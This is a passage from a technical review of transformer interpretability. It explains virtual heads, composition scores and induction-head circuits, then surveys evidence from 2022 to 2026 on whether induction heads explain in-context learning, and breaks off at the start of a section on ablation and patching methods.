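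V-composition changes what the later head moves but not where it attends. Suppose the first-layer head attends from "cat" to "the" with weight 0.8, and the second-layer head attends from "sat" to "cat" with weight 0.5. Some information about "the" then reaches "sat" through "cat", with weight 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Summing these products over all intermediate positions gives the combined attention pattern, $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$, and the combined OV matrix is $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$. The pair therefore has the same mathematical form as a single head, and Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. Q- and K-composition can't be reduced to a virtual head because the earlier head's output affects the later head's pattern through a softmax.

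A model with two layers of 12 heads has 24 ordinary heads and 144 virtual ones, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of layers. Elhage and colleagues speculate that large models use virtual heads for tasks too small to need a full head, such as carrying forward the tense of earlier verbs. They often saw heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two tokens back, possibly because two one-token-back heads in succession already have that effect.

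### A score for composition

To find out which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues measured how much of what one head can write falls in the subspace that another head reads. They multiplied the relevant matrices and compared the size of the product with the sizes of its factors. For K-composition, the score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \,\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

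where $\lVert M \rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M$. Q-composition uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ in place of $W_{QK}^{h_2}$, and V-composition uses $W_{OV}^{h_2}$.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the earlier head writes only to the first, so its OV matrix has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. If the later head's QK matrix is the same, the score is 1. If the QK matrix instead has its only 1 in the bottom right corner, the product is zero and so is the score. Random matrices overlap somewhat by chance, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. Most pairs of heads scored well below that average.

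"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" originally reported only K-composition in the model it examined, between a single first-layer head and several second-layer heads, which were the induction heads. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the token two positions back.

Chris Olah later published a correction to this result. The group's software had applied the reordering shortcut for eigenvalues to Frobenius norms, where it is not valid. For

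$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

the product $AB$ is zero and has norm 0, while $BA$ equals $A$ and has norm 1. The faulty score responded strongly to the link between the previous-token head and the induction heads and filtered out other composition. The corrected scores still show that link, but they also show that two of the induction heads rely on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. The circuit in this model is therefore less simple than the 2021 text suggests.

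### Which terms affect the loss

The composition score uses only the weights, so a high score doesn't show that a connection matters on real text. Elhage and colleagues checked the importance of virtual heads separately by measuring the model's loss with and without them. Virtual heads exist only in the expanded equations, so there is no single activation to set to zero. The method instead runs the model several times:

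1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add nothing to the stream. The loss now reflects only the direct path.
3. Run it with the same patterns, and add the outputs saved in step 2 in place of the new ones. Since the heads in step 2 read bare embeddings, this gives the loss for the direct path plus the individual heads. Save the new outputs too.
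4. Repeat, adding the outputs saved in step 3. These include what second-layer heads read from first-layer heads, so a two-layer model is now complete.

The virtual heads account for the improvement in loss from step 3 to step 4, which was small. Among the individual heads, those in the second layer mattered most. Elhage and colleagues concluded that work on this model should focus on the direct path and the individual heads, though they expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

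The test attributes no benefit to Q- or K-composition, because every run reuses the complete model's attention patterns. If a first-layer head only guides a second-layer head's attention, the test attributes the benefit to the second-layer head. The previous-token head plays this role for the induction heads.

### The induction circuit on A B C A

Quanta Magazine (2022) illustrates the behaviour with the made-up name "Doctor Gigamuru". When "Doctor" appears again, the model should predict "Gigamuru". In the sequence A B C A, the model should predict B after the second A. To do so, it has to attend to the token after the first A, because attending to the first A and copying it would predict A.

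The previous-token head, in the first layer, makes this possible by attending from each position to the one before and writing that token's identity into the stream. B's position then contains "B", from its own embedding, and "preceded by A", from the head. C's position contains "preceded by B", and the second A's contains "preceded by C". The head writes this information into a different subspace from the tokens' own identities, so later heads can read either separately.

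In the second layer, the induction head at the second A forms a query from that token's identity. It forms keys from the "preceded by" marks. The query matches the key at B, so the head attends to B, reads B's own identity and raises the logit of B. Different weights carry out each step:

| Step | Weights |
|---|---|
| Attend from B to the first A | QK circuit of the previous-token head, using position |
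| Write "preceded by A" at B | OV circuit of the previous-token head |
| Form a query from the second A | $W_Q$ of the induction head |
| Form a key from the mark at B | $W_K$ of the induction head (K-composition) |
| Copy B and raise its logit | OV circuit of the induction head, then the unembedding |

Suppose a matching position scores 5 and every other position scores 0. The softmax then gives B a weight of 0.98 and the other three positions less than 0.01 each. If full attention to a token adds 4 to its logit, the head adds about 3.9 to B's logit, 0.05 to A's and 0.03 to C's.

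If the previous-token head attends only one position back, the K-composition term of the score is

$$e_i^T\, W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}\, e_{j-1}$$

This compares the destination token with the token just before the source. The table $W_E^T W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E$ gives the result for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. For induction, the entries that pair a token with itself must be high.

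When the current token has not appeared before, the induction heads attend to a special token at the start of the text. The value vector there is small, so even a large attention weight moves little information. Elhage and colleagues therefore often plotted attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vector, which shows how much information a head moves from each position.

*Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024) describes later work by Aditya Singh, Ted Moskovitz and Andrew Saxe that divides this process similarly. Singh and colleagues trained a model to label handwritten characters from examples in its input, and held chosen steps fixed during training to see how the loss curve changed. They distinguished three subcircuits: attending to the previous token and copying it forward, matching queries to keys, and copying the label to the output.

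### Testing the explanation

Elhage and colleagues first looked at induction heads on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, where the heads help complete names that span several tokens, such as "Dursley" and "Potters". A single well-known paragraph is weak evidence, and a head could complete names correctly because it had learned which tokens usually go together.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" tested the induction heads on a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. Ordinary statistics about which token follows which are useless on such a sequence, but the heads still attended from each token to the one that had followed its earlier copy. This is strong evidence about what the heads do, though other mechanisms could produce the same attention pattern.

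Elhage and colleagues then tested the mechanism against the weights. If the explanation is right, an induction head's OV circuit should copy, and the K-composition term of its QK circuit should match tokens with themselves. Both should then have mostly positive eigenvalues, for the same reason as in the one-layer copying test. When they plotted every head by how positive its eigenvalues were in the two circuits, all the induction heads fell in the corner where both were extremely positive.

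They considered whether the test was circular, since they had picked out these heads for their large K-composition scores. But a large score doesn't imply positive eigenvalues, because multiplying a matrix by −1 leaves its norm unchanged and reverses the sign of every eigenvalue. The same argument applies to the faulty scores, which were also norms. Like the one-layer version, the test shows matching only on average.

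*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies a stricter test to a two-layer attention-only model. It first replaces the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on other, randomly chosen sequences to measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

Some induction heads match more than one token. In the sequence A B C X B D A B, B appears twice before the last B, followed once by C and once by D. A head that compares only single tokens matches both earlier Bs. If the stream at C also records that A came two tokens earlier, and the stream at the last B records that A came just before it, a head can use Q- and K-composition together to compare these records and favour C. Elhage and colleagues had seen first-layer heads in other two-layer models that attend slightly further back than one token, presumably for this purpose, and the corrected scores suggest something similar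 here.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also reports that large language models contain many induction heads, which again rely on K-composition with a previous-token head. But it is less clear in large models that a single head is the right unit to study. According to a later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, it is an open question to what extent the heads within a layer are in superposition.

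The circuit also shows how attention patterns can mislead. The induction head's pattern shows which token the head is about to copy, but the previous-token head's pattern looks trivial and doesn't show that the induction head depends on it. Gradient-based attribution can miss this connection too, because the softmax is nearly flat at a weight of 0.98. A small change in the score changes the weight by only 0.02 times as much, compared with 0.25 times at a weight of 0.5. The method may therefore give little credit to the first A, although the match depends on it.

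### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, a token's key contains no information about the token before it. For example, the next token should be B after A B C D A and D after A D C B A. A head without position information computes the same query at the final A in both sequences, and the same keys and values for the earlier tokens, in a different order. Its output is a weighted sum of the values, so it is identical for both. Position information lets the head distinguish the sequences, but it doesn't add information about the previous token to the key at B.

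Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved how expensive it is to work around this. In their version of the task, the model must output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token, or a special symbol if there is no earlier copy. They show that a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, vectors of $m$ numbers and $p$ bits of precision can solve the task for inputs of length $n$ only if

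$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

which means that the product must grow at least in proportion to $n$. Two layers can solve it with a constant number of heads, a constant width and precision that grows only with the logarithm of $n$, provided the vocabulary is no larger than the input length.

The proof treats the transformer as a way of sending messages. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob has the position of one bit he wants to know. Alice may send Bob one message, which must be at least $k$ bits long. If it were shorter, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would get the wrong answer for one of them.

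Suppose Alice's string is 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second bit. They form the sequence

$$0,\; \mathbf{1},\; ?,\; \mathbf{0},\; 0,\; \mathbf{1},\; ?$$

in which the bold symbols are Alice's bits. Bob places a question mark before the bit he wants and zeros before the others, and the sequence ends with another question mark. A model that solves the induction task outputs 0 at the end, which is the bit Bob wants.

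In a one-layer transformer, each of Alice's tokens contributes to the final output independently of Bob's. She can therefore summarize her half of each head's computation by sending Bob the weighted average of her value vectors and their total weight. With suitable rounding, this takes $mp$ bits per head, or $hmp$ bits in total, up to a constant factor. Bob adds his half and computes the answer. Since no message shorter than $k$ bits can work, $hmp$ must grow with $k$, and therefore with $n = 2k + 1$. The argument fails for two layers, because after the first layer the vectors at Alice's positions can depend on Bob's symbols.

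The result covers any position encoding and any processing of each position after attention, so a larger MLP at the end wouldn't help. But it concerns how the required model size grows with input length, and it requires a correct answer on every input. A one-layer model with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has an $hmp$ of about 147,000, while the 2,048-token context of Elhage and colleagues' models would hold only about 1,000 of Alice's bits. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out their one-layer models performing induction within that context. Finding out what such models learn requires training them. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and others in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on the task, while two-layer transformers could learn it.

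Theoretical papers often use "induction heads" to name a task rather than a component. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) defines the task as a function from sequences to sequences, and notes that it has several variants with slightly different solutions. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, extends the task by chaining lookups. In its example, "baebcabebdea", the last "a" before the final one is followed by "b", so ordinary induction predicts "b". The two-hop version then finds the previous occurrence of that "b" and predicts the token that followed it, "c". The paper proves that the depth required for k hops grows with the logarithm of k, assuming a conjecture about parallel computation. Matching longer contexts doesn't require more depth in the same way. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers can represent induction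 heads on Markov chains of any order, where the next token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones.

### Induction through positions

Two layers can also produce induction through Q-composition, by passing on a position instead of a token. In A B C A, a first-layer head at the second A attends to the first A and copies its position, 1, into the stream. A second-layer head reads that number into its query, adds one and attends to position 2, where it copies B as before. The first-layer head searches for the earlier A, whereas in the K-composition circuit the second-layer head does.

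Adding one to a position can be a simple matrix operation. Many models encode positions with sines and cosines, which place each position on a circle at a fixed angle from the last. Moving forward one position is then a rotation, which the second head's QK matrix can include. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of operation pointer arithmetic.

This route requires position information in the residual stream, because the values a head copies are computed from the stream. Elhage and colleagues' models added position information just before computing queries and keys, so their values didn't contain it. Rotary attention, a popular way of encoding position, also keeps it out of the stream. The Decision Transformer's time embeddings are in the stream, so its heads could in principle use either route. But adding one to a time embedding would only point to the next step of the episode, and a head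 would still have to select the RTG, state or action within it.

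## Whether induction heads explain in-context learning (2022 to 2026)

Elhage and colleagues worked out how induction heads operate in a two-layer model without MLPs. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They called their evidence "preliminary and indirect". Later experiments support part of the claim. Much of the disagreement about it comes from two meanings of "in-context learning".

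"In-context learning" has two meanings. The more popular one is few-shot learning, where a prompt contains several worked examples of a task and researchers measure how often the model completes a new example correctly. In the other, the input can be any text, and researchers measure how much better the model predicts late tokens than early ones. Olsson and colleagues chose the second meaning because it is more general and doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, though they acknowledged that it doesn't isolate any particular behaviour.

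### The models and the measurements

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, each trained once. The small models had 1 to 6 layers, with or without MLPs. The full-scale models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The researchers saved 200 snapshots of each small model during training, but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale model.

Their in-context learning score is

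$$\text{Loss}(\text{500th token}) - \text{Loss}(\text{50th token})$$

averaged over many texts of 512 tokens. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. A score of −0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, taking a geometric average. The two positions were a fairly arbitrary choice, but other choices led to the same conclusions.

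The score measures only the difference in loss between the two positions. Suppose a small model's loss falls from 3.4 to 3.0, and a large model's falls from 2.4 to 2.0. Both score −0.4, although the large model predicts better throughout. Olsson and colleagues found nearly this pattern in fully trained models with two or more layers, which all scored about −0.4 regardless of size. The large models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score does not measure.

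The group also changed the definition of an induction head. The eigenvalue tests of 2021 are hard to apply to models with MLPs, so the new definition depends on how a head behaves on random tokens. It has two parts:

- **Prefix matching.** The model reads 25 random tokens repeated four times. The score is the average share of attention that goes from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier copies.
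- **Copying.** The model reads 25 random tokens. The score, on a scale from −1 to 1, measures how far the head's direct effect raises the logit of the token it attends to rather than the logits of the others.

In the small attention-only models, both scores correlated well with the weight-based measures. A head needs to have high values for both scores to count as an induction head. Full-scale models with more than 16 layers contained a few heads that matched prefixes well but had negative copying scores.

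### A sudden change early in training

In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly. Early in training, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats below the loss at the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the gap grew to roughly 0.4 nats and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. The one-layer model never formed induction heads, and its in-context learning hardly improved.

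The models' predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* changed as induction would suggest. They became better at predicting the last token of "Dursleys", a word that had appeared before, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

More than 75 per cent of the final in-context learning appeared during this period, but Olsson and colleagues classed this as only correlational evidence that induction heads caused it. The models may instead have been learning to compose layers in general, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form together. The timing is also weaker evidence in the full-scale models because they had so few snapshots. Although the score stays constant after the change, the mechanisms behind it may not. The loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training, so the model may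 need new mechanisms to gain the same 0.4 nats from a lower starting loss.

### The smeared-key experiment

To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. Their "smeared key" models do without a previous-token head by mixing each key with the one before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own value of $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. In the sequence A B C A, if $\sigma(\alpha)$ is 0.1, then nine-tenths of the new key at B comes from A. If the query from the second A matches A's key, the head will therefore attend to B without needing another layer.

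With smeared keys, a one-layer model went through the sudden improvement that ordinary one-layer models lack, and a two-layer model went through it earlier than an otherwise identical model with normal keys. Olsson and colleagues called this interventional evidence, of medium strength for small models and weak for large ones. It suggests that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the improvement, but large models may have others. Smeared keys would also help any other head that depends on what came before a source token, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of induction heads.

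### Removing heads from small models

The strongest evidence came from ablation. Olsson and colleagues set the output of one attention head at a time to zero, with the attention patterns frozen. They found that almost all in-context learning in the small attention-only models came from the induction heads, and described this evidence as causal and strong.

Ablation suits attention-only models because their logits are nearly a sum of separate contributions, and only the heads can bring in information from earlier tokens. In models with MLPs, the contributions may not be additive. For example, an MLP might use information from two heads but work almost as well with one, so removing either head alone would have little effect. Olsson and colleagues therefore rated the ablations as medium evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small models with MLPs. They had no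 ablations for the full-scale models, where a complete set would have required a lot of compute.

Removing most of the other heads in the attention-only models appeared to increase in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the context. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, early predictions suffer more than late ones. In-context learning is measured by the gap between the two, so it can appear to increase even when the model gets worse.

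Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a replication in a comment published with the paper. He replaced the attention scores of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions and measured how much of each head's effect on the loss remained. For the previous-token head, attending exactly one token back recovered 99 per cent of the effect. For the induction head, matching one token recovered about 65 per cent, and adding two-token matches raised this to about 75 per cent, which left about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

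### Extending the claim to large models

Olsson and colleagues next looked for induction heads that do more than copy repeated text. In their 13-billion-parameter model, they found one that helped with translation. Given a sentence in English, French and German, it attended to the word in an earlier language whose translation should come next. Another head handled a made-up classification task with lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". The label depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At the colon, this head gave about 65 per cent of its attention to the correct earlier positions.

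Both heads also passed the literal test on random tokens, with prefix-matching scores of 0.85 and 0.94. But the translation head's copying score was only 0.20, compared with 0.69 for the classification head and 0.89 for a head that mainly copied text. Olsson and colleagues suspected that later layers process the translation head's output further. They selected these examples by hand and claimed only that the examples make a general role for induction heads plausible.

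The mechanism of induction heads gives good reason to expect that they contribute something to in-context learning, but not a way to estimate how much. If earlier layers give similar vectors to words with similar meanings, an induction head's matching step will find related words as well as identical ones. The head then works like a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar earlier case and predicts the same outcome. However, Olsson and colleagues could not reverse engineer induction heads in models with MLPs. They also reported signs that GPT-2 uses the alternative circuit that passes on positions instead of tokens, so heads can behave alike while working differently.

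The last argument in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" was that all the measurements looked similar in small and large models. If large models learned from context in some other way, one might expect some measurement to differ. The main alternative the paper considered was that larger models, which have more heads, also form other kinds of composition during the sudden change, and that these together contribute more to in-context learning than induction does.

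Olsson and colleagues graded each argument themselves. For the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning, their grades were:

| Argument | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden change in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
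| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| Heads that match loosely | None | None | Plausibility |
| Known mechanism | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Similarity across sizes | None | None | Analogy |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" expresses more confidence that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning. It rates the evidence for this claim as strong and causal in both kinds of small model, and as medium in large ones.

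### Why the heads appear suddenly

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied the sudden change in a two-layer attention-only model. Each input contained two handwritten characters with labels, followed by a character that matched one of them. The labels changed at random between inputs, so the model could find the answer only from the examples in that input. For a long time its accuracy was about 50 per cent, because it had learned only to choose between the two labels present. Then its accuracy rose quickly to 99.99 per cent.

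The three parts of the circuit (the previous-token step, matching and copying) are useful only together, which Singh and colleagues illustrated with a model that learns the product of three vectors. A version with single numbers shows why learning stalls. Suppose the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

Gradient descent then increases $a$ at a rate of $(1-abc)\,bc$. If all three numbers are 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1 and $a$ is still 0.1, it is 0.9. Each part learns slowly while the others are weak, and then they all speed up together.

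When Singh and colleagues fixed two of the three parts in their finished form from the start of training in the real network, the third improved much more smoothly. A sudden drop in loss can therefore come from gradual changes in several parts. This explains the timing of induction heads, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms forming in the same period in larger models.

The experiment also revealed a problem with removing one head at a time. The second layer had eight heads, and removing the strongest reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point. Keeping the strongest and removing the other seven also left accuracy at about 98 per cent. Because the strongest head and the other seven could each perform the task without the other, a researcher who tested heads one by one might conclude that none of them mattered. Training with only one second-layer head also succeeded, but it took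 longer.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a modified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the model's parameters, and found in experiments that three of those dimensions account for the emergence of an induction head. The time an induction head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length.

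### Ablation in larger language models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran the kind of test missing from the 2022 paper. They studied the open language models Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and measured few-shot accuracy rather than the difference in loss between early and late tokens.

They ranked heads by prefix matching and replaced the outputs of the top 1 or 3 per cent with their averages. In Llama-3-8B, 1 per cent is about ten heads. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads from the same layers. In one task, the model had to label a sequence of letters "Foo" if it repeated two letters, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if it was random. Guessing gives 50 per cent. With ten examples in the prompt, the accuracies were:

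| Heads changed | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Random 1% | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| Top 1% for prefix matching | 59.7 | 73.4 |
| Random 3% | 79.7 | 84.1 |
| Top 3% for prefix matching | 51.5 | 72.5 |
| Top 3%, induction attention blocked | 58.7 | 61.2 |

For the last row, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but prevented them from attending to certain tokens that an induction head would use, such as those that followed an earlier colon or label. In Llama-3-8B this reduced accuracy nearly as much as removing the heads' outputs, and in InternLM2-20B it reduced accuracy more. This links the loss of accuracy to the induction pattern and not just to the heads.

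The heads also mattered in a task where the model couldn't simply copy. It had to distinguish pairs such as a fruit and an animal from pairs such as a piece of furniture and a profession. The prompts excluded examples that shared a word with the query, as "mango monkey" does with "mango shark". With ten examples, removing the top 3 per cent of heads reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 99.4 to 69.4 per cent, while removing random heads reduced it to 98.3 per cent.

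Crosbie and Shutova measured how much models improved on ordinary language tasks when given ten examples instead of none. When the task was to classify sentences as subjective or objective, removing the top 1 per cent of heads from Llama-3-8B eliminated 63.8 per cent of this improvement, compared with 11.8 per cent for random heads. Results on other tasks were less consistent. In a hate-speech task, removing the top heads did not reduce the improvement much more than removing random ones.

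Crosbie and Shutova concluded that induction heads are a fundamental mechanism of few-shot learning, but noted that their tests could not show it was the only one. They also selected heads by prefix matching alone, without testing for copying, so some of these heads may have done something other than copy the information they attended to.

### Function-vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested one such alternative. Researchers had found that some heads produce a compact representation of the prompt's task, called a function vector. If the examples pair each word with its opposite, an induction head might copy a word from an earlier example, while a function-vector head would supply something like "give the opposite".

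To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the average in place of the head's normal output. Let $\tilde p$ be the shuffled prompt, $\bar a$ the average and $P(y)$ the probability of the correct answer. The function-vector score is

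$$P(y \mid \tilde p,\ \text{head output} = \bar a) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

If inserting the average raises the probability of "cold" after "hot", for example, the head carries information about the task.

They compared the top 2 per cent of heads on this score with the top 2 per cent on induction in 12 language models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the others. But the scores were correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head was at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing many induction heads will also remove some function-vector heads.

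Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and vice versa, then measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing the induction heads that were not also top function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still reduced accuracy substantially. The difference grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model removing either group had a similar effect.

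The results were different for the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, which is how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. The two measures therefore test different abilities, and a result for one shouldn't be assumed to hold for the other.

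The comparison may favour function-vector heads on few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt selected function-vector heads by their effect on answers in few-shot prompts, but selected induction heads by their attention on random tokens. They used separate tasks for selection and testing, which reduces this problem, but the selection of function-vector heads still resembles the final test more closely. Because they kept the top function-vector heads, the measured effect of induction also leaves out any contribution from heads that do both.

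This overlap may explain part of the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, who did not separate the two kinds of head. It is less clear that the overlap explains their blocking experiment, which blocked only attention to tokens that induction would select, though a head might use the same attention pattern to build a function vector. The tasks also differed. Crosbie and Shutova's clearest results came from artificial patterns with arbitrary labels, where referring back to particular examples is especially useful.

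Induction heads may still help function-vector heads to form. In the Pythia models, a set of open language models with saved training snapshots, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training that later declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They suggested that models learn induction first and replace it with a more effective mechanism, but they did not remove induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads would form anyway. Their suggestion also doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

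*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division in three more models: a standard baseline, one that gained layers during training, and one that used some of its layers repeatedly. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance on 19 tasks more, while removing induction heads hurt the advantage of late tokens more. But removing a larger share of the induction heads hurt both abilities more in the grown and looped models than in the baseline. How much induction heads matter therefore depends on the model's architecture and training, as well as on the measure.

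### Copying tokens and copying words

The 2022 paper described heads that could both copy random tokens and translate. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found two kinds of induction head with different roles. Token-level heads copy individual tokens and are vital for reproducing nonsense. Concept-level heads copy whole words, attending to the last token of a multi-token word, and are responsible for tasks such as translating single words.

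Feucht and colleagues report that these two routes operate independently. When they removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. This supports the 2022 idea that something like induction can work on meanings. However, a test with random tokens is designed to find literal copying, so it may miss the heads that matter most for meaning. The translation head in the 2022 paper had a low copying score, which would fit this explanation, although Olsson and colleagues found that the head did match prefixes on random text.

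### What the training data must contain

Decision Transformers learn from recorded episodes, so the conditions under which induction heads form may matter more for them than the heads' exact role in large language models. Tom Lieberum, a master's student who commented on the 2022 paper, found that models trained on synthetic data could easily learn induction with a context of only four tokens. He argued that the important question is how much induction helps predict a particular dataset.

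Crosbie and Shutova cite work by Chan and others (2022) showing that in-context learning emerges when the training data contain many rare classes and items often appear in clusters. Looking back at earlier examples in the context is useful under these conditions because clustering makes a recent example likely to be relevant, and a model has few chances to memorise a rare class. Reddy (2023) also studied how data affect the emergence of in-context learning, using measurements of internal activity that track progress during training. Singh and colleagues intervened on the network instead because such measurements are correlational.

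Singh and colleagues varied the number of character classes and the number of labels. More classes made matching slower to learn without affecting copying, and more labels made copying much slower to learn without affecting matching. Both changes therefore delayed the formation of induction heads.

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) studied natural and synthetic text and found that a simple equation using batch size and context size predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. Whether they form depends strongly on how often pairs of adjacent tokens repeat and how reliable those repetitions are. If A B appears early in a text, induction helps only if A appears again and B usually follows it. When both frequency and reliability were high, these repeated pairs were enough to produce induction heads.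 Other properties of the data, such as the overall distribution of tokens, mattered near the boundary between data that produces induction heads and data that doesn't.

These conditions are not specific to language, and Singh and colleagues' experiment with images shows that the mechanism can form without text. But a set of recorded episodes may not meet the conditions. The most direct use of induction in a Decision Transformer would be to find an earlier visit to the current state and raise the logit of the action that followed. This cannot happen if the agent walks straight to a goal, because no state repeats.

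Even repeated states may not be enough to make induction useful. If the recorded agents always turn left at a certain junction, the model can learn this rule in its weights. Suppose instead that half of the episodes come from an agent that always turns left there, and half from one that always turns right. If nothing else in the input identifies the agent, the model can predict the turn on the first visit with only 50 per cent accuracy. On a second visit, if the first is still in the model's context, copying the earlier action gives 100 per cent accuracy. Induction is useful when behaviour varies between episodes but is consistent within each one.

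Singh and colleagues also cite their own 2023 finding that a model can lose its in-context learning ability if training continues for long enough. A search for induction heads in one finished model can therefore miss heads that existed earlier.

### The claim that survives

The evidence still supports the 2022 claim for small attention-only language models, where induction heads cause nearly all of the improvement in prediction from early to late tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, bases its causal claim on the attention-only model and describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex. In those models, induction heads help predict later tokens and copy text exactly, and they appear to support some few-shot tasks. The broader claim that they account for most in-context learning at every size doesn't hold for few-shot learning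 in the larger models that Yin and Steinhardt tested.

Yin and Steinhardt also argue that their results count against strong forms of universality, because the relative importance of the two kinds of head changes with model size even among language models. Decision Transformers are closer in size to the small models, but they have MLPs and learn from very different data. A researcher who finds an induction head in a Decision Transformer still has to show that the model uses it to choose actions.

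## Testing circuits by ablation and patching (2022 to 2026)

An attention pattern can suggest what a head does without showing that the model depends on that head. To test this, researchers change the head's output and measure the effect on the prediction. Decision Transformer researchers adopted two such interventions from work on language models. Ablation removes a component's output, and activation patching replaces it with the component's output on a different input. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a detailed early example, used both to trace a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small.

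### Zero and mean ablation

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Suppose a head writes between 4 and 6 in some direction, depending on the input, with an average of 5. Later layers adapt to values near 5 during training. Setting the output to 0 removes both the variation between inputs and the constant 5, and losing the constant may disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps for this reason. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, 5, which removes only the variation.

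A component's average output can still be unrealistic. If a head writes either 1 or −1, later layers never receive the average of 0 in normal use. Redwood Research's 2022 post *Causal Scrubbing* recommends resampling, which replaces the component's output with its output on another, randomly chosen input. Researchers usually want to test whether a component carries information relevant to the task, not whether the model could do without it. A resampled output has realistic values but no connection to the current input. However, the model may never produce that output together with the other activations in normal use.

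### Activation patching

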